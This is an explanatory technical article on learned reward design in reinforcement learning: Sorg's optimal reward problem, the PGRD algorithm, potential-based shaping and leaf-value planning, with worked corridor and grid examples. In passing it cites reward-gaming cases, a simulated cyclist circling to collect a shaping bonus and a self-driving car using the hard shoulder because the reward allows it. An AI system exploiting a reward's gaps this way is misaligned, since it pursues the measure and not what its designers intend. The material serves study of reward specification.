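# Gradient-based and meta-learned reward design

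## An agent's reward and its designer's objective

Gradient-based and meta-learned reward design is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Usually a person writes the reward function and judges the program by the same reward it trains on. These methods separate the training reward from the measure of success. The designer fixes the measure, and an algorithm adjusts the reward until the trained program scores well on that measure. Later methods also adjust the program's loss function or its whole learning procedure. Satinder Singh and colleagues first posed the formal problem in 2009, with evolution in the role of the designer. A year later, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues took the same view and asked which inborn rewards would bring an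 animal the most evolutionary success.

### Agents, returns and the policy gradient

An *agent* is a learning system that interacts with an environment. At each time step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical *reward* $r_{t+1}$. Its *policy* $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. An *episode* is one stretch of interaction from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) also defines a *lifetime*, which is an agent's whole training run from a fresh start and usually contains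 many episodes.

Many of the methods rest on the *policy gradient*, a formula for the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the expected return $J(\theta)$ goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Here $G_t$ is the part of the return that the agent collects after taking action $a_t$. The other factor, the *score function*, is the direction in parameter space that makes $a_t$ more probable. The agent acts, weights each of these directions by the return that followed, averages them, and moves its parameters a small step in the resulting direction. This makes actions that preceded high returns more likely. The agent learns this way from its own experience, without a model of its environment.

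Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a 2000 paper reposted in 2025, write the score function as $\nabla\mu/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy. This equals $\nabla\log\mu$, since the derivative of a function's logarithm is the function's derivative divided by its value. They also explain that the policy has to be random because an agent that always takes the top-rated action switches abruptly when two ratings cross, so its return has no derivative at that point.

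Nothing in the formula depends on where the rewards come from. If someone substitutes a different reward, the same calculation climbs a different return.

### Evaluation and guidance

In standard practice, a single reward both evaluates the agent, by defining good performance, and guides it, by entering the planning or learning algorithm that produces its behaviour. Sorg's (2011) doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses a separate function for each purpose. The *objective reward*, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the one by which the designer judges behaviour. The *learned reward*, also called intrinsic or internal, is the one the agent plans or trains on, and an algorithm tunes it. People who write rewards by hand often make the same split without naming it. For example, a chess programmer who cares only about winning may still reward the program for capturing a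 queen, because wins are too rare to learn from.

An agent can earn more of its designer's objective reward when it acts on a different reward. Suppose an agent starts in the leftmost of four cells in a corridor, and food lies in the rightmost, three steps away. The objective reward is 1 for reaching the food and 0 for any other step. The agent chooses whichever move, left or right, brings the higher immediate reward, and picks at random when they tie. In the first two cells both moves bring 0, so it moves at random (a move into the end wall leaves it in place) and takes seven steps on average to reach the food. If it instead receives 0.1 for arriving in the second cell, 0.2 for the third and 1 for the fourth, moving right always brings the higher reward, and it reaches the food in three steps. Over many episodes, its average objective reward rises from 1 every seven steps to 1 every three.

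An agent that could see three steps ahead would have walked straight to the food given only the objective reward. The gain comes entirely from the agent being *bounded*, meaning that its planning, memory, model or data are too limited for it to compute or learn the best behaviour. The corridor example shows that an agent can be bad at maximising one reward but better at maximising another, because rewards differ in how much foresight it takes to maximise them. This answers a doubt Sorg himself raises, that an agent bad at maximising one reward might be bad at maximising any other.

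Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured the effect in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it would have to look eight steps ahead to find a reward. The researchers set the agent's reward to a weighted sum of the objective reward and a bonus for actions it had not recently tried in its current state, then searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent moves at random whatever its reward, and at depth 8 or more it already acts optimally, so changing the reward did not help in either case. At the depths in between, it improved performance a lot, in some cases as much as two extra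 steps of planning would.

The next experiment removed the depth limit and let the agent see the worm only when standing on it. With the objective reward, this agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far below the 0.0060 of an agent moving at random, because it kept returning to places it had just found empty. With tuned reward weights, it ate 0.0745. An agent that remembered which corridors it had already checked ate 0.1153, so tuning the reward closed more than half of the gap between the agents with and without memory.

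### The nested problem

The search for a good reward is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let $r_\eta$ be a reward function with adjustable parameters $\eta$, let $A(r_\eta)$ be the agent that plans or learns with that reward, and let $M$ be its environment. The problem is to find

$$\eta^{*}=\arg\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{\text{obj}}(h)\;\big|\;h\sim\langle A(r_\eta),M\rangle\,\big]$$

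where $h$ is the history that results when the agent acts in the environment and $G^{\text{obj}}(h)$ is the total objective reward along it. The expectation on the right is the *outer objective*. The parameters $\eta$ affect it only through the agent's behaviour, and the formula does not require the learned reward to resemble the objective reward in any way. $M$ can also stand for a task drawn at random from a *task distribution*, a set of tasks with their probabilities; Sorg treats such a distribution as a single environment that begins with a coin toss.

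If the objective reward is among the candidates, the best candidate is guaranteed to do at least as well as the objective reward. Real searches only approximate the best candidate, though, so the reward they find may do worse than the objective reward.

Algorithms for this problem have two loops. In the *inner loop*, the agent plans or learns with the current reward. The *outer loop* measures the agent's performance on the outer objective and adjusts $\eta$. The earliest outer loops tried many rewards and kept the best. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead compute a gradient through the agent's planning procedure. Zheng and colleagues use a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of the outer objective taken through the agent's learning updates.

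The inner and outer loops can use different information. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) imagine a company that trains a robot chef in laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratches, water damage and breakages. Customers' kitchens have no such sensors. The outer loop can use the full objective reward in the laboratory to produce an inner loop that works without it. Beck and colleagues also point out that people still have design work to do, but it shifts from the learning algorithm to the training environments and the parts to be learned.

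Evolution has the same two-level structure, with reproductive success as the outer objective and an animal's likes and fears as the reward it learns from. Sorg cites an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about why people fear even a snake they know is harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart and a mistake can kill, so fearing all snakes serves them better than trying to fear only the dangerous ones.

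A better reward may exist but not be worth the computing time needed to find it. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) compared agents with equal computing time per decision in a small foraging grid. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, agents that used part of their time to improve their reward outperformed agents that used all of it to plan more deeply. With more time, the agents that only planned did better. The comparison counts all of the search time against one agent, whereas a designer who finds a reward once and reuses it for a long time can spread the search time over all of its uses.

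### Potential-based shaping

There is an older way to alter a reward, and it comes with a stronger promise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Shaping can go badly wrong. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a small bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it, and the cyclist went round in circles collecting the bonus. Ng and colleagues avoid this by restricting the form of the addition. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

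$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When these additions are summed over an episode with the usual discounting, they cancel in pairs, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, provided the potential is zero at the end of the episode (in an endless task with bounded potentials, discounting removes the final term). The agent has no control over its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies, including which is optimal, does not change. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the additions around any closed loop sum to zero, so riding in circles earns no extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

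The guarantee holds because potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the estimates an agent starts with. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers agents that store a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. With shaping, such an agent makes the same updates as it would without shaping if its initial estimates were higher by the potential of each state.

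For the one-step agent in the corridor, a potential that rises towards the food is enough, because it sends the agent right at every cell. But the guarantee concerns the optimal policy, which a bounded agent may never reach, and the best behaviour it can reach is sometimes different. In one of Sorg's experiments, a dark room in the middle of the grid covers two cells that give the same reading on the agent's location sensor. With the objective reward, the agent repeatedly enters the room, leaves on the side it came from, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward found in the search includes a heavy penalty for places where the agent's predictions have been failing. With this reward, the agent walks around the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 for the best route that avoids the room. An agent with a better memory would probably walk through the room.

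The learned reward can reverse the designer's preferences, so it may not describe what the designer wants. Another of Sorg's agents can eat bait, worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry the bait past barriers and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Sorg varied the time available and searched for the best reward at each setting. With a limit between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, and the best reward made eating bait strongly positive and eating fish strongly negative. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward made eating bait negative and eating fish positive. Agents given the designer's objective reward, even with the most favourable constant added to it, did not gain from fishing until the limit reached about 40,000 steps.

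Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed during training, and distinguishes methods that add to the task's reward from methods that replace it. A learned reward changes whenever the outer loop updates it, and the agents of Zheng and colleagues train on the learned reward alone. Only the score on the outer objective ties their behaviour to the optimal policy.

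### Reward, loss and update rule

The outer loop can learn a reward, a loss or a whole update rule. When it learns a *reward*, the agent keeps a standard algorithm such as the policy gradient, and only the numbers that go into $G_t$ are new. A *learned loss* replaces more of the algorithm. It is a trained function $L_\eta$ of the agent's policy and experience, and the agent updates its parameters by gradient descent on it. This function may have no recognisable return term. An *update rule* is the full procedure that turns experience into parameter changes. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as an executable training procedure with a differentiable loss at its core, plus any extra networks and internal state the procedure trains along the way. The leading example is DiscoRL, from Oh and colleagues in 2025. According to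 *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), DiscoRL's learned rule matches or beats human-designed policy-gradient objectives on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter video-game benchmarks.

A learned reward inserted into the policy gradient gives a particular loss, and a loss combined with an optimiser gives a particular update rule. Learned losses are therefore a wider category than learned rewards, and learned update rules are wider still. The wider categories give the outer loop more freedom, but a reward is easier to reuse. Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of *what* to strive for and a policy as knowledge of *how* to act. A reward works more slowly because it changes behaviour only through learning, but an agent with a different body or learning algorithm can still use it.

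These methods differ from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of human behaviour, and preference learning, which infers one from people's answers to questions, such as which of two outcomes they prefer. Those two approaches are used to find out what the objective is. As Bratman and colleagues point out, the methods here start from an objective reward that the designer already has, and the outer loop learns from the agent's score on it. Sorg explicitly assumes that the designer understands his or her own preferences, and he also describes how this assumption fails. In his example, a designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, and the car drives on the hard shoulder because nothing in the reward discourages it. Learning the reward would not fix this if the outer objective has the same gap, because the outer loop would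 favour whatever reward gets the car to its destination soonest, even if the car drives on the shoulder to do so.

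## Learning a reward for an agent that plans a few steps ahead

Testing candidate rewards one by one is practical for two or three reward weights but not for hundreds. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues replaced that search with Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), an algorithm that adjusts a single agent's reward slightly after each action. The agent's planner is a fixed procedure for turning a reward into behaviour, so changing the reward's parameters changes the policy. This makes them policy parameters too, and PGRD can tune them with the policy gradient.

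### How the planner turns a reward into an action

PGRD improves agents that plan afresh at every step. Such an agent receives an observation $o$ and has a model $T(o'|o,a)$, its estimate of the probability that action $a$ will lead from $o$ to the observation $o'$. The model may be wrong. The agent also keeps an internal state $i$, a summary of its history, such as how long ago it last visited each place. Its reward is a weighted sum of features,

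$$r_\eta(i,o,a)=\eta^{\top}\phi(i,o,a)$$

where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describe the situation and the action, and $\eta$ is the list of weights that PGRD will learn. The planner scores each action with a recursion:

$$Q_0(o,a)=r_\eta(i,o,a),\qquad Q_d(o,a)=r_\eta(i,o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'|o,a)\,\max_b Q_{d-1}(o',b)$$

At depth 0 an action's score is just its immediate reward, and the model plays no part. At depth $d$ the planner adds the discounted score of the best continuation, averaged over the outcomes that the model predicts. The calculation forms a tree with the current observation at its root, and the planner holds $i$ and $\eta$ fixed throughout the tree. (Sorg's thesis counts the same trees by their horizon, which is $d+1$.)

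Because the policy gradient needs a random policy, the agent draws its action from a *softmax* distribution over the scores at the root:

$$\pi_\eta(a)=\frac{e^{\tau Q_d(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q_d(o,b)}}$$

A larger parameter $\tau$ makes the agent take the highest-scoring action more reliably. The planner still calculates scores inside the tree as if the agent will always choose the best action.

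Suppose three cells lie in a row. The agent starts in the left cell, and the food is in the right one. The agent can go left or right, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. Any action in the food cell eats the food, earns an objective reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Let the planning depth be 1, the discount 0.95 and $\tau$ 100. At the start, the planner adds the reward for the present action to the discounted reward for the next one. The agent cannot be in the food cell for either action, so both moves score 0 and it chooses each with probability 0.5.

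With a bonus of 0.01 for acting in the middle cell, going right scores $0.95\times 0.01=0.0095$ and going left still scores 0, so the probability of going right becomes $1/(1+e^{-0.95})$, or about 0.72. Once the agent is in the middle cell, the food is within its planning range. The bonus doesn't affect its choice there, because both moves earn it.

### The gradient through the planning tree

PGRD has to find such bonuses automatically. Its outer objective $U(\eta)$ is the average objective reward per step over an endless run. By the chain rule, the gradient of $U$ combines the effect of the action probabilities on the objective reward with the effect of $\eta$ on the action probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient methods already estimate the first effect from experience, but the second requires a derivative through the planner.

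For the softmax, this derivative is

$$\nabla_\eta \pi_\eta(a)=\tau\,\pi_\eta(a)\Big[\nabla_\eta Q_d(o,a)-\sum_b \pi_\eta(b)\,\nabla_\eta Q_d(o,b)\Big]$$

A change in $\eta$ makes an action more probable if it raises that action's score by more than the average increase over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) gives this form. The 2010 paper leaves out the weight $\pi_\eta(b)$ inside the sum, apparently by mistake, since without it the changes in the probabilities would not add up to zero.

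The remaining piece is $\nabla_\eta Q_d$, and the maximum inside the recursion looks like an obstacle to computing it. But a tiny change in $\eta$ normally leaves the best action the same, so the derivative of the maximum is the derivative of the best action's score. If $b^*(o')$ is the action with the highest $Q_{d-1}$ at $o'$, then

$$\nabla_\eta Q_d(o,a)=\nabla_\eta r_\eta(i,o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'|o,a)\,\nabla_\eta Q_{d-1}\big(o',b^*(o')\big)$$

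and the recursion ends at $\nabla_\eta Q_0=\nabla_\eta r_\eta$. It has the same shape as planning itself. With a reward that is linear in its features, $\nabla_\eta r_\eta$ is simply $\phi$, so $\nabla_\eta Q_d$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to meet along its planned path. The agent can compute scores and gradients in the same pass, and the added cost grows only in proportion to the number of reward weights. The tree grows exponentially with depth whether or not the agent learns its reward, and the 2011 paper adapts the gradient to planners that sample the tree.

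The recursion comes from *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007, reposted in 2012). Neu and Szepesvári used it to imitate an expert by adjusting a reward until the policy planned from it matched the expert's recorded actions. PGRD uses the same derivative but adjusts the agent's reward to increase the designer's objective reward, so it needs no expert.

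In the three-cell example, let $\eta$ be the size of the bonus, starting at zero. The score for going right rises by 0.95 per unit of bonus, and the score for going left stays the same. The probability of going right therefore rises at a rate of $100\times0.5\times(0.95-0.475)=23.75$. At that rate, a bonus of 0.01 would raise the probability to about 0.74, close to the exact value of 0.72.

### The trace and the update

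The agent in the example eats two steps after the move that brought it within range of the food. To connect the two, PGRD keeps an *eligibility trace* $z$, a fading record of the parameter changes that would have made its recent actions more probable. After each action it updates first the trace and then the reward weights:

$$z_{t+1}=\beta z_t+\frac{\nabla_\eta\pi_\eta(a_t)}{\pi_\eta(a_t)},\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+\alpha_t\big(r^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}z_{t+1}-\lambda\eta_t\big)$$

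The fraction is the score function from the ordinary policy gradient. The trace decay $\beta$, with $0 \le \beta < 1$, sets how quickly the influence of old actions fades. The step size is $\alpha_t$, and $\lambda$ pulls the weights gently towards zero, which keeps them bounded. The reward in the update is the designer's objective reward. The learned reward enters only through the planner, so making it larger does not directly increase the reward being maximized.

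If $\beta=0.9$, $\alpha=0.0002$ and $\lambda=0$, and the agent goes straight to the food on its first trip, its first move adds $100\times(0.95-0.475)=47.5$ to the trace. The next two actions add nothing, because the bonus does not affect the choice in either cell, and the trace fades to 38.5 by the time the agent eats. The update then sets the bonus to about 0.0077, which raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to about 0.675. If the agent had bumped into the wall once before setting off, that move would have added $-47.5$ to the trace and cancelled most of the credit, and the bonus would have been only 0.0008.

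The trace and the update come from OLPOMDP, an earlier policy-gradient algorithm. Bartlett and Baxter designed it in *Stochastic Optimisation of Controlled Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* for problems in which the agent does not observe the full state. It learns from one unbroken run of experience and needs no knowledge of the hidden state. PGRD at depth 0 is exactly OLPOMDP with a softmax policy, because there is no tree, the score of an action is its reward, and the reward weights set the action probabilities directly. Depth 0 is therefore a natural baseline for the experiments, since any gain over it comes from planning.

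PGRD also inherits the weaknesses of OLPOMDP. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2011; first published in 2001) describes the trade-off in choosing $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the systematic error of the gradient estimate shrinks in proportion to $1-\beta$, but its variance grows as $1/(1-\beta)^2$. A small enough step along an imperfect estimate still improves the average reward if the estimate points within 90 degrees of the true gradient. On a toy problem with three states, OLPOMDP needed about 1,000 steps to reach a near-optimal policy, whereas a version that gathered experience before each policy change needed about 100. Baxter and colleagues also tried OLPOMDP on a neural network that steered a puck towards a target, but could not get it to find a good solution reliably. Sorg chose OLPOMDP for its simplicity and notes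 that, in principle, any policy-gradient method could replace it.

### The theorems and their assumptions

One of the three theorems that Sorg and colleagues state about PGRD concerns the derivative through the planner. If the derivatives of the reward with respect to its weights are bounded, then $\nabla_\eta Q_d$ exists and obeys the recursion above at every depth, including unlimited planning with a discount, except on a set of weights with measure zero (one that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely miss). Neu and Szepesvári had already proved the unlimited case. They showed that a small change in the weights changes the scores by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. By a classical theorem, any function with this property has a derivative almost everywhere.

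The exceptions occur where two actions inside the tree tie for best, because the maximum has a kink there. Ties are common in practice. For example, if an agent starts with a sparse objective reward and a separate weight for every action in every observation, actions initially tie almost everywhere in its tree because nearly all the rewards are zero. When actions tie, the algorithm picks one of them and follows its derivative. Neu and Szepesvári showed that this still gives a *subgradient*, a generalised slope that is defined even at a kink.

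The convergence theorem guarantees that the reward weights settle, with probability 1, at a stable resting point of the averaged update, where the approximate gradient balances the pull towards zero. Such a point is typically a local optimum of the designer's return, and the theorem does not promise the best reward overall. It assumes that:

- the observations, actions, hidden states and internal states are finite in number, and the agent's model stays fixed;
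- for any fixed reward, the environment and the agent's internal state together have a unique long-run distribution, so the starting point does not matter in the end;
- the algorithm never lands on weights at which the policy has no derivative;
- $\lambda$ is positive, and the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

The experiments in the same paper break several of these conditions. They use a fixed step size and set $\lambda$ to zero, with hard limits on the weights instead. The fixed step size had a practical reason, since learning became intolerably slow when Baxter and colleagues tried shrinking steps with OLPOMDP on the three-state problem. Two of the experiments also let the agent learn its model as it goes. According to Sorg's thesis, the features that count steps since a visit violate the assumption of a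 finite internal state. The good results show that PGRD can work outside the conditions of its proof, but the proof does not explain why.

The remaining theorem answers the worry that planning might get in the way. An agent at depth 0 can represent any softmax policy if it has a separate reward for every action in every observation. Putting a planner between the reward and the action might make some of those policies unreachable, especially if the planner's model is wrong. To show that it does not, take any table of action scores $C(o,a)$ that a depth-0 agent could use, and give the planning agent the reward

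$$r(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'|o,a)\max_b C(o',b)$$

With this reward, $C$ satisfies the planner's recursion at unlimited depth, so planning returns exactly the scores in $C$. The reward subtracts in advance what the planner will add. This works for any model $T$, however inaccurate, because the reward corrects for the model the agent uses. The proof covers unlimited depth, and Sorg and colleagues describe the extension to limited depth as straightforward. The result does not guarantee that gradient ascent will find the right reward.

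### Experiments in the foraging grid

Three of the four experiments use a variant of the foraging grid with three dead-end corridors and one worm. In this variant, one move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction. The worm is never more than six steps away, so an agent that plans to depth 6 with a good model doesn't need a different reward. The researchers compared agents that adapted their reward with agents that kept the initial one.

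For each planning depth, the plots show the best combination from a range of step sizes and trace decays. PGRD learns within one lifetime, but tuning these settings used many lifetimes, and the plots do not count that experience.

In the main experiment, the agent sees the worm and learns an accurate model by counting how often each action leads to each outcome. Its reward starts as the objective reward. The results average 130 trials of 5,000 steps at planning depths from 0 to 6. Agents that adapted their reward did significantly better than agents that did not at every depth below 6, but adaptation brought no gain at depth 6. The unadapted agents learned the same kind of model, so better predictions cannot explain the gains at the lower depths. With equal experience, deeper planners did better than shallower ones, and all of them outperformed the depth-0 agent, which is plain OLPOMDP.

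Sorg and colleagues ran this experiment with two kinds of reward. One was a table with a separate weight for each of the 324 combinations of observation and action. The other had four features: the objective reward, a constant, a *recency* feature that is high when the agent has not visited its location for a long time, and a similar feature for the time since it last took a given action there. With the table, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible performance, as the theory allows. With the four-feature reward, agents at depths 0, 1 and 2 stopped improving before they got there, but agents at depths 3, 4 and 5 reached it faster than they did with the table.

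PGRD learns faster with the compact reward because that reward already contains a search strategy. Rewarding the agent for going to places it hasn't visited recently moves it from one corridor to the next until the worm is within its planning range, so PGRD only has to learn how large that reward should be. With the table, PGRD has to learn separately what to do in each cell for each position of the worm.

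However, the strategy depends on planning. The location feature has the same value for every action available from the agent's current position, so at depth 0 it adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax. Only an agent that looks ahead can act on it. This helps explain why OLPOMDP did badly with the compact features. Sorg expected the feature for individual actions to be redundant and included it partly to test whether PGRD could learn to ignore it.

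The next experiment gave the agents a wrong model, one with no walls between the corridors, and prevented them from correcting it. These agents used the reward table with small random initial weights, because starting from the objective reward led to very poor exploration. Learning took more than ten times as long as with the correct model, and deeper planners learned more slowly because they relied more on passages that didn't exist. The depth-0 agent, which ignores the model, learned fastest. Averaged over 36 trials, agents at every depth still reached the best possible performance within 50,000 steps, as the theorem about representable policies suggests they could. The agents that did not adapt are a weak baseline here because they kept their random initial rewards, although Sorg notes that even a depth-6 agent with the objective reward would do poorly with this model.

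A reward learned this way corrects for a particular set of errors. If someone later repaired the model but kept the reward, those corrections would no longer be needed and could make the agent behave worse.

In the third grid experiment, the agent sees the worm only when standing on it. It learns its model as if it could see everything, so it expects worms at the corridor ends as often as it has found them there, even in a corridor it has just checked. Agents that kept the objective reward did worse when they planned than when they did not. Over 260 trials, PGRD with the recency features improved performance at every depth, slightly at depth 0 and much more at greater depths. Exhaustive search in the earlier work on bounded agents had shown that a bonus for neglected actions helps an agent with this handicap. Here the agent learned, while foraging, how much weight to give such a bonus.

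The reward table failed in this setting because it assigns a fixed reward to each observation, and an empty corridor end looks the same whether the agent checked it recently or long ago. The table can represent every policy that depends only on the current observation, but good foraging here requires memory, which the recency features supply.

### Acrobot and exploration

The fourth experiment used Acrobot, a standard control problem in which a two-link arm hangs from a fixed shoulder. The agent can apply torque only at the elbow and must swing the tip to one arm's length above the shoulder, which earns an objective reward of 1 and resets the arm. The angles and speeds are continuous, so no table can list every state. The agent had a perfect model but could not search deeply enough to find the best action. Its reward features were the objective reward and, for each action, the two joint angles,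 their speeds and the height of the tip.

Over 80 trials of 50,000 steps each, agents that adapted these weights did better on average than agents that kept the objective reward, and PGRD at depth 6 outperformed OLPOMDP. This result extends beyond small grids, but the researchers supplied the height of the tip as a feature. Earlier work had used the same quantity as an alternative objective for this task, so PGRD started with a strong indication of what counts as progress.

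In all of these experiments, PGRD acts on its current reward and learns from whatever happens, without exploring systematically. If it starts from the objective reward and the goal lies beyond its planning range, it moves at random until it happens to reach the goal. Until then, the objective reward is zero and the learned weights do not improve. Reaching the goal this way could take a very long time in a large environment with rare rewards. Bratman and colleagues treat PGRD as a second learner, a critic whose actions are choices of reward function and whose own reward is the designer's. Sorg makes a similar observation and asks whether this second learner might also benefit from a reward different from the objective one.

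### When a reward is only a policy

The theorem that planning does not reduce the set of representable policies implies that a reward table can produce any policy, whatever the model. Learning the table may therefore amount to learning a policy in another notation. In an extreme case given by Sorg, the reward is 0 for the action that a chosen policy prescribes and $-1$ for every other action. An agent that maximises this reward will follow the policy at any planning depth and with any model, because following it gives a total reward of 0 and any deviation makes the total negative. The reward is then a list of instructions, with no goal that the agent could pursue differently if circumstances changed. At the other extreme, a reward of 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere leaves the whole route to the planner, and almost any policy could be the best one, depending on the model.

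PGRD's outer objective does not distinguish between these extremes. It measures behaviour, so two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the training agent score the same, even though they can have very different effects on another agent. Suppose a depth-0 agent in the three-cell row has a learned reward of 1 for going right from the start, 0.1 for going right from the middle and 0 for everything else. It compares only the immediate rewards in each cell, so it goes right both times and eats regularly. An agent with the same reward but a planning depth of 1 behaves differently. In the middle cell, going right scores 0.1, while going left scores 0.95 because it brings the agent back to where it can earn the reward of 1 again. This agent shuttles between the first two cells and practically never eats. Deeper planning does not help, because shuttling earns more of the learned reward.

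A small set of features rules out many such tables. The four recency features cannot encode a separate instruction for every cell and every position of the worm, so PGRD has to learn a general preference. The best behaviour may then be out of reach, as it was for the shallow planners in the foraging grid. A person still chooses the features, and that choice determines much of what the learned reward can mean. Sorg lists guidance for choosing features among the open problems.

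Sorg regards this flexibility as an advantage, because a designer can specify an agent's goal, its exact actions or something in between. He also expects rewards to transfer to new environments better than policies do, since a planner combines the same reward with a new model to produce new behaviour. He cites the reward that led an agent around the dark room, which also produced near-optimal results in a second grid where the objective reward did badly. However, Sorg found that reward's weights by search rather than by gradient. The four PGRD experiments test each learned reward only in the agent and environment that produced it, so they don't show how well a reward learned by gradient would transfer.

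## What a learned reward can correct that a value estimate at the search horizon cannot

Designers of shallow planners usually keep the reward unchanged and add an estimated value at the last state of each searched path to account for what lies beyond the search horizon. Claude Shannon described this method for chess programs in 1950. In 2011, Sorg and colleagues compared it with learned rewards and proved that a suitable reward can reproduce the effect of any such estimate, and that some rewards have effects no estimate can produce. Whether these additional effects help the agent depends on where in the search its planner makes errors.

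### Why a leaf value is a form of shaping

Suppose a planner looks $H$ actions ahead, along a path $h=s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_H$, and then stops. (An $H$ of 1 corresponds to depth 0 in the foraging experiments.) The last state is a *leaf* of the search tree, and a *leaf value* $L(s)$ is an estimate of the return still to come from there. With the leaf value, the path scores

$$G^{L}_H(h)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}+\gamma^H L(s_H)$$

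Now remove the leaf value and use $L$ as the potential in potential-based shaping, so that each step earns an extra $\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)$. The path then scores

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t L(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t L(s_t)=G^{L}_H(h)-L(s_0)$$

As before, the intermediate potentials cancel, but this time both the first and the last remain. Every path from the current state starts at $s_0$, so the two scores differ by a constant and rank the paths identically. The same is true at any state further down the tree, where the constant is again the same for every available action. The planners that Sorg and colleagues study therefore behave identically with a leaf value and with the matching shaped reward.

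Shaping normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but here the term $\gamma^H L(s_H)$ depends on the agent's actions, so it can change the ranking. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent can end an episode in a state that gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, or in one that gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the worse ending whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. This is a fault for a learning agent, and Grześ corrects it by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. But a planner with a short horizon benefits from the term, because it carries information about what happens beyond the search horizon.

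Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, tested a shaping potential on a standard problem. An agent in a grid gains 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and gains 10 for leaving. It can check the rocks before deciding whether to sample them. With a short horizon, the unshaped agent left as soon as it could, because the reward for leaving was certain and close. With a potential that favoured learning about all the rocks before leaving, the agent earned much more of the original reward.

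### Two paths to the same state

A general reward can also distinguish between paths that end in the same state. Sorg and colleagues prove this with two paths from $s_1$ to $s_3$, one through $s_2$ and the other through $s_4$. The actions are the same on both, and the objective reward is zero throughout. Shaping gives both paths a score of $-L(s_1)+\gamma^2L(s_3)$ for any potential $L$, because the potential of the middle state cancels. A general reward can subtract 1 for entering $s_4$, so that the second path scores 1 less than the first. The scores that shaping can produce are therefore a strict subset of those that general rewards can produce.

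A designer who can choose any reward therefore gains nothing by also tuning a leaf value, as Sorg points out in his thesis. But if the reward has only a few features, it may not be able to reproduce the effect of the leaf value, and the designer may benefit from tuning both.

The extra freedom does not help a planner that searches every action and outcome to a fixed depth with a correct model. If $L$ is the true value of acting optimally from each leaf, the planner's scores are exact at any depth, and no reward can improve on them. If $L$ is wrong, deeper search reduces the effect of its errors. According to *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026), the error in a score at the root is at most $\gamma^H$ times the largest error in the leaf values. With a discount of 0.95 and ten steps of search, that bound is about 60 per cent of the largest leaf error.

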